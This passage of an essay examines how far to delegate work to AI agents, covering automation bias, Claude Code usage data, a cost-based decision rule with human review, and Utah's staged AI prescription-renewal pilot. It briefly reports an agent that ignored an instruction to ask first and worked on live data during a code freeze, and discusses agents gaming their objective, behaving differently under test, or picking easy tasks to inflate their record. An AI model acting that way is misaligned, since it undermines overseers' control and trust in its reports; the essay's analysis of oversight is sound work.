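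Taking over is also difficult because skill and knowledge fade with disuse. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, but one who is out of practice tends to overshoot and correct repeatedly. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has no time for that, and probably faces an unusual fault that demands more skill than normal work.

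Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

Bainbridge's argument applies only in part to software agents. She recognised that the right remedy depends on how fast things go wrong and whether the process can stop safely. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a driverless car's remote staff may have only seconds to act. Most programming work can wait while someone spends an hour reading the code. Loss of skill is a more general problem. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which students who used coding agents completed more of their tasks at first but understood the code less well.

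### The substitution myth

The ironies of automation contradict what human-factors researchers call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over part of a person's job and leave the rest unchanged. This belief often accompanies the method, proposed by the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951, of listing what people and machines each do better and dividing the work accordingly. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) explains that this method tends to leave people with the tasks machines cannot do and with monitoring, which people do badly. The method also ignores that whether a person or a machine is better at a task can depend on the situation.

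A new machine can create work that nobody planned. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes a computerised system for monitoring patients during heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the staff had to find out before each operation which sensor fed which channel, label and calibrate the channels, and bring up a particular window. They did this so routinely that they called the result the "normal" screen, although the system never produced it on its own.

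Coding agents have also changed the work people do. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in about six months, while the share spent deploying and running software rose from 14% to 21%. The figures cover only what people used the agent for, but they suggest that agents do more than speed up existing work.

The user's knowledge still mattered. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15% of sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices still succeeded by this standard 4% of the time and experts 15%. Part of the difference may come from how Anthropic measured expertise. The classifier's rating depended on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session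 that went badly could make its user look less knowledgeable. If the pattern is real, people who delegate work need the kind of knowledge that Bainbridge expected them to lose by delegating it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to adopt a machine's advice without checking it independently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which drew on aviation, medicine and military work. They attributed the tendency to how people divide their attention. When people are busy and their assistant is usually reliable, they turn their attention to something else.

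*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors respond to AI advice that cites sources. The 46 participants worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and each answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, they saw the AI's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could change their own answer.

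The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's advice. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table shows the cases in which the doctor and the AI disagreed and one of them was right.

| | Doctor thought a citation supported the AI | Doctor thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right, doctor wrong at first:** doctor adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
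| **AI wrong, doctor right at first:** doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Citations that seemed relevant were therefore associated with better decisions when the AI was right and much worse ones when it was wrong. The lower row is based on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supportive citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Doctors already persuaded by the AI's answer may have read its sources more generously.

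The doctors more often trusted the AI too little than too much. In 61 cases they were wrong and rejected the AI's correct advice, while in 17 they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. A hospital that responded to automation bias by telling its doctors to distrust the AI could lose more correct diagnoses than it saved.

The harm from automation bias depends on how often the advice is wrong as well as on how people respond to it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which adopting a wrong AI prediction harmed pathologists' accuracy in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so about one wrong prediction in ten harmed accuracy. That rate is less reassuring for anyone planning to use a weaker system, which would be wrong more often.

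A more accurate system can reduce uncaught errors even if it makes people less careful. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and its user catches 90% of the errors, leaving uncaught errors in 1% of all cases. A new version is wrong only 1% of the time, but the user checks less carefully and catches only half of the errors. Uncaught errors fall to 0.5% of cases. If the user stopped checking altogether, the rate would return to 1%, and the new version would save effort without making the results safer.

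### From approving to watching

Anthropic responds to worries about over-trust by saying that experienced users supervise differently, approving fewer individual steps but watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns supports this, because people who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less.

Requiring a person to approve every step is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, and took this as a sign that many were clicking without reading. The approval rate alone is not enough to establish that, because careful and careless users can have the same rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A careful user might reject those ten and 20 others that were merely unhelpful. A careless user who rejected 30 at random would also approve 97%,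 but would stop only 0.3 dangerous requests on average. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. This is a better clue, and it suggests that they do think about some decisions, although people may also have more reasons to disagree with a plan than with a single command.

The interruption rate has a similar weakness, since it does not count mistakes that users missed. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), but another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted.

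Bainbridge thought people could not keep watch for long. In Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer called Kai describes running three or four sessions at once and checking in when he needs to. Nobody can follow four agents closely, so he depends on noticing which one needs him. When the agent reviews code for him in a way that affects other teams, he goes back to checking each review himself.

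The agent can do some of the monitoring itself by stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but the Princeton study found that agents' confidence poorly predicts which of their answers are wrong. Relying on the agent to ask would not have helped Lemkin, whose agent went ahead despite an instruction to ask first.

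Unlike Bainbridge's operators, programmers can often check an agent's finished work before anyone uses it. They can run tests, compare versions and undo changes. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners combine such reviews with limits set in advance and monitoring while the agent works. The mix depends on the risk, their trust in the agent and how much time they have. Anthropic acknowledges that its findings may not apply to fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. A lawyer, for example, may have to reread every case an agent cites.

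## Deciding what to delegate

An owner can let a machine act alone, have someone review its decisions, or leave the work to people. The best choice depends on how often the machine is right, how much harm its mistakes do, and how well and how cheaply a reviewer can catch them.

### A simple decision rule

Suppose an airline is considering an agent to decide refund requests. Let p be the probability that the agent decides a request correctly, G the gain from a right decision and L the loss from a wrong one. If the agent acts alone, each decision is worth on average

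pG − (1 − p)L.

The airline could instead have a person review each decision before it takes effect. Let c be the cost of a review and d the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Each decision is then worth

pG − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c.

Review prevents an average loss of (1 − p)dL per decision, so it pays when

c < (1 − p)dL.

The formulas count a caught error as worth nothing. If the reviewer also corrects it, review is worth somewhat more.

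In an invented example, a right decision gains 1, a wrong one loses 10, and an employee who decides requests by hand is worth 0.6 per decision after wages and mistakes. If p is the probability that the agent decides correctly, the agent alone matches the employee when p − 10(1 − p) = 0.6, or when it is right about 96.4% of the time. If a wrong decision loses 1,000, the agent has to be right about 99.96% of the time to match the same 0.6.

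Now suppose the agent is right 95% of the time. Alone, it is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, which is less than the employee. If a reviewer catches 80% of its errors and review subtracts 0.1 per decision, the agent is worth 0.95 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.75, which is more than the employee. If the agent improves to 99%, review lowers its value slightly, from 0.89 to 0.87. The table shows the best choice at each level of accuracy, with the same reviewer and employee.

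| Loss from a wrong decision | Leave it to the employee | Use the agent with review | Let the agent act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Below 90% | 90% to 98.75% | Above 98.75% |
| 1,000 | Below 99.85% | 99.85% to 99.99% | Above 99.99% |

The Princeton researchers who studied agents' reliability made a similar point to the US government in the university's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). They wrote that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. In the airline example, such an agent is worth 0.6 with review, the same as the employee, and −0.1 without it.

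The airline should include other people's losses in L. A customer wrongly denied a refund bears most of the loss, so an airline that counted only its own losses would set L too low. Legal liability can correct this. The Princeton researchers cite a 2024 case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, as establishing that organisations are legally responsible for what their agents tell people.

### What checking costs

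A computer can check a proof in Lean quickly, whereas an expert may need as long to check a piece of open-ended research as to do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) therefore recommends dividing a task until each part is easy to verify, for example with automated tests. All three work at Google DeepMind, and they have not tested the framework they propose. This advice suits software better than work that requires judgement, because every part of a plan can pass its own check even when the plan as a whole is bad.

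Delegation also takes work that the formulas leave out, such as writing instructions, arranging access and building the checks. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that short, predictable and unimportant tasks may not be worth delegating. A critical task may need so much monitoring that it is cheaper to have a person do it. In the airline example, the agent with review gains 0.15 per decision over the employee. If the system costs 3,000 to set up, it breaks even after 20,000 decisions, a number that a large airline could reach quickly but a café never would.

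Shoham, whom Fortune (2026) quoted in February, thought that for most business processes, making agents reliable often took more work than it was worth. Better models reduce that work, so the balance may have shifted since. Another of the magazine's sources, Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe, was happy to let an agent track the news while he slept, but not answer customer feedback. That fits the rule, because missing a news story does much less harm than offending a customer.

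### Where the rule breaks down

The rule treats p as known, but owners have to estimate it, and a test can give the wrong answer. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) attributes the failure to one of the tool's inputs, which was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors do this when they suspect sepsis, so the tests had given the tool a clue that would not be available when a hospital needed the warning.

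Even a fair test may include too few decisions. When an error costs 10, the agent working alone does as well as the employee if its error rate is about 3.6%. By the rule of three, about 80 decisions without a mistake would show that the agent is at least that good. When an error costs 1,000, it would take about 7,500 decisions without a mistake.

Failures can also share a cause, as when a power cut stalled Waymo's cars, and an average failure rate doesn't show this. Shared blind spots weaken review too. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors would together catch 96% if they worked independently, but still only 80% if they missed the same ones. A model reviewed by a second copy of itself may well have this problem. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if most agents rely on a few underlying models, one weakness could cause failures across many companies.

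Average performance is a poor guide to what to delegate when a mistake is irreversible. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance each day of destroying a company's only copy of its records. Over a year, the chance rises to 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. Even if the company makes a profit from the agent on most days, it might be unwise to keep using it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that software should retry automatically when a reversible step fails, but stop or call a person when an important irreversible step fails.

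Making actions reversible can be easier than making the agent more accurate. If the airline could undo most wrong refunds, so that the average loss fell from 10 to 1, the agent alone would need 80% accuracy to match the employee, instead of 96.4%. The Princeton researchers consider undo mechanisms especially important where nobody reviews an agent's actions before they take effect.

Reviewers get tired, so d tends to fall as the number of decisions rises. If a reviewer catches only half of the 95% agent's errors, reviewed delegation is worth 0.6, no better than the employee. If the reviewer catches less than 20%, the review costs more than it saves. Tomašev and colleagues want software to let routine cases through and require more effort on uncertain or critical ones, such as a written justification from the reviewer. An airline could measure d by planting known errors among the decisions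 and counting how many the reviewer finds.

Reviewers also need the means to act. According to Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), effective oversight requires knowing what the system can and cannot do, seeing what it does, being able to control it, and intervening in time. The report found that companies often rely on users to keep agents safe without giving those users the authority or resources to do it. They risk becoming "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

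Finally, the system's aims may differ from the user's. Economists call this the principal-agent problem when it arises between people, as when a salesman recommends whatever pays him the most commission. Tomašev and colleagues say that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that developers can accidentally give them the wrong objective. If the airline trained its agent to minimise complaints, the agent might learn to prevent them by approving every request.

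Errors of this kind are harder to catch because they look like success on whatever the owner measures. Tests may also miss them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A record of real work is therefore better evidence than a test score. Limits on what the agent can do, such as a cap on refund size, protect the airline regardless of the agent's aims.

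### Handing over only the confident cases

An agent's accuracy usually varies from case to case, and an owner who knows which cases are easy can do much better than one who knows only the average. Suppose 90% of refund requests are routine and the agent gets 99% of them right. The other 10% are unusual, and the agent gets only 59% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 95%, as before.

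| Policy | Average value per decision |
|---|---|
| Agent decides everything alone | 0.45 |
| Employee decides everything | 0.60 |
| Agent decides everything, with review | 0.75 |
| Agent decides routine requests alone, employee decides the rest | 0.86 |

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out the best way to divide cases like this for systems that recognise patterns. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains, the system should decline to answer whenever the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of declining. In the airline example, let q be the probability that the agent is right about a particular request, and H the value of having the employee decide it. The agent should decide the request only if

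qG − (1 − q)L ≥ H, or q ≥ (H + L) / (G + L).

With the figures above, the threshold is 10.6/11, or about 96.4%. This equals the earlier break-even accuracy, but the airline now applies it to each request rather than to the average. For any given error rate, Chow's rule passes the fewest cases to people.

The rule works only if the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. If the agent reported 95% confidence on every request, the employee would have to decide them all. If the airline let the agent decide a random 90% of requests, the average value would be about 0.47, compared with 0.86 when the agent decides the routine ones. The Princeton study found that real agents are weak at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

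*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. An airline might find, for example, that its agent is overconfident about medical cancellations but not about duplicate bookings, and could then require more confidence for the medical ones. The paper tests this method on classifying satellite and aerial images, where the categories are fixed in advance, but an agent that does varied office work has no fixed list of categories.

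An airline can also sort requests by fixed rules, such as sending every claim above $500 to an employee. These rules don't depend on the agent's confidence, but they catch only the difficulties that someone anticipated. The table assumes that the employee is worth 0.6 on every request, but an employee who sees only the unusual ones after sorting will probably take longer over each and make more mistakes.

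### How fast to extend authority

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to delegate consequential decisions slowly. They argue that a system has to prove itself in less critical settings long before anyone trusts it with important decisions, and that a system without common sense would fail those earlier trials. Driverless cars developed this way, with each improvement letting companies test them in slightly harder conditions. The process took over two decades because driving mistakes do so much harm.

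This is partly a prediction about how organisations behave, and there are exceptions. Replit's agent had access to live data before anyone had shown that it would obey a code freeze. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention a New York City chatbot that was apparently released without adequate testing and told businesses to break the law. Their argument is stronger as advice, but success in an easy setting is good evidence about a harder one only if the two involve similar problems.

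Adoption can be slow without a person approving every action. Narayanan and Kapoor think such approval usually becomes a formality or loses out to a cheaper, less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and minimal access. They also object to laws that recognise only "fully automated" and "not fully automated" decisions, because under such laws a company gains nothing by adopting a level of oversight in between.

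Tomašev and colleagues would let authority change much faster. In their framework, new agents would face spending caps and compulsory oversight, while agents with a good record would work with little intervention. Software would grant access to sensitive systems only during a task, and withdraw it at once if the agent's record worsened or its behaviour looked suspicious. An agent that delegated part of its work to another could pass on only the permissions needed for that part.

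An agent can build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest credentials for particular skills in place of a single score. They also expect competition to push agents to skip resource-intensive checks, so they want rules requiring some checks, for example on financial transactions and health data.

Others stress the harm of delegating too little. Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions in Utah, makes this argument in its proposal to the state, which is included in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and patients who cannot get a renewal may stop taking their medicine. In the decision rule, the alternative to delegating is therefore sometimes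 that nobody does the task. If that alternative were worth −1 instead of 0.6, the break-even accuracy in the airline example would fall from 96.4% to about 82%.

Doctronic has a commercial interest in the argument, and the number of patients who would otherwise go without medicine is hard to establish. But the logic is sound, and people without a financial stake have used it too. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who thinks that government agencies' devotion to procedure can undermine the legitimacy they hope to gain from it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, warns against slowing the development of defences while adversaries improve their attacks. People may be unable to defend a network by hand this year even if they could last year.

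Much of the disagreement is about how much is lost by waiting for evidence. Little is lost when people already do the work well and a trial would soon settle whether to delegate it. Waiting matters more if the work is not getting done, or if the evidence can come only from using the system. In those cases, an owner can give the system limited authority at first and collect evidence while using it.

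### Utah's three phases

In Utah's trial, the Doctronic system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, but it is not allowed to start new treatments, change existing ones or handle controlled substances. It asks patients about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and passes complicated cases to a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, doctors review renewals soon after the system issues them. In phase three, they check a random sample. The system has to show that it is safe in each phase before the next begins.

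In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial. They had learned of it only after it started. Officials refused, saying a doctor was still reviewing every decision. That is a good answer for phase one, but it does not address whether the later phases would be safe, and the officials did not say in their reply what results would count as safe.

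Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. When the system declined to renew, doctors considered it too cautious 31% of the time.

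The gap between 91% and 97% shows how hard it is to measure p when experts disagree. It is generous to count a decision as right if either doctor approves, but too harsh to treat every request for more information as an error. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. The doctors also judged decisions the system had already made, which makes automation bias more likely. A better test would have some doctors decide before seeing the system's answer.

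The number of cases reviewed also matters. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If none of the first 250 suffered a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or about one patient in 83. If none of the 1,250 did, the upper limit would be about one in 417. The later reviews protect patients less, since someone may have taken the wrong medicine before a doctor checks. Seven months into the trial, the system was still in phase one.

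Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and his colleague Matt Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs. Either change would make the evidence already collected less relevant. Results from a cautious version do not show how the system will behave when it approves more renewals, and its record with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence of how it would handle diabetes injections.

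### Evidence, retests and expiry dates

The decision rule can supply the targets that Utah's officials left out of their reply. The table applies it to the airline's refund agent at 95% confidence, assuming that an error costs 10.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Suggest a decision, which the employee sees only after deciding | At most 12 errors in 200 requests, which shows an accuracy of at least 90% |
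| Full review | Decide, with a person approving each decision | No errors in 240 requests, or at most 6 in 1,000, which shows an accuracy of at least 98.75% |
| Sampling | Decide alone up to a spending cap, with a person checking one decision in ten | A separate trial for any higher cap or new type of request |

The airline should also decide in advance what results would return the agent to the previous stage. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests a week, and the airline checks 100 of them and returns to full review if it finds four or more errors. If an update raised the error rate from 1% to 5%, this rule would have about a 74% chance of catching the change in the first week. If the rate stayed at 1%, the rule would cause a false alarm about one week in 50. The agent would make about 50 wrong decisions in the first week at the 5% rate, so sampling suits refunds better than decisions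 that could kill someone.

Even a well-founded judgement of an agent's ability goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that in one year the coding tasks agents could reliably complete grew from under 10 minutes of human work to about half an hour. At the recent growth rate of METR's time horizons, a year-old judgement understates the length of the tasks agents can complete by a factor of almost seven. An owner who never retests may keep paying people to check work that no longer needs it.

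New versions can also be less reliable, so the Princeton researchers recommend retesting at regular intervals. A reasonable schedule for the refund agent would be to retest it whenever the model, its tools or the type of request changes, and at least every three months. Reviewing 1,000 decisions costs 100, and moving a 99% accurate agent from full review to acting alone saves 0.02 per decision, so the saving covers the retest after 5,000 decisions, which takes the airline five weeks. A business with 50 requests a week would do better to keep the reviewer.

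Software can enforce an expiry date on an agent's permission to act. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a digital credential that names the agent, the person responsible for it and what it may do. The permission lapses on a set date unless someone renews it, and the owner can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves. Utah's draft agreement also expires, after 12 months, and either side may end it at any time.

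An expiry date on an agent's permission is useful only if people can take over the work when the permission lapses. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that a machine could have done, so that they keep their skills. This makes the work slightly less efficient, but an airline that has dismissed everyone who can judge a refund will find it hard to let the agent's permission lapse, even if the agent fails its retest.
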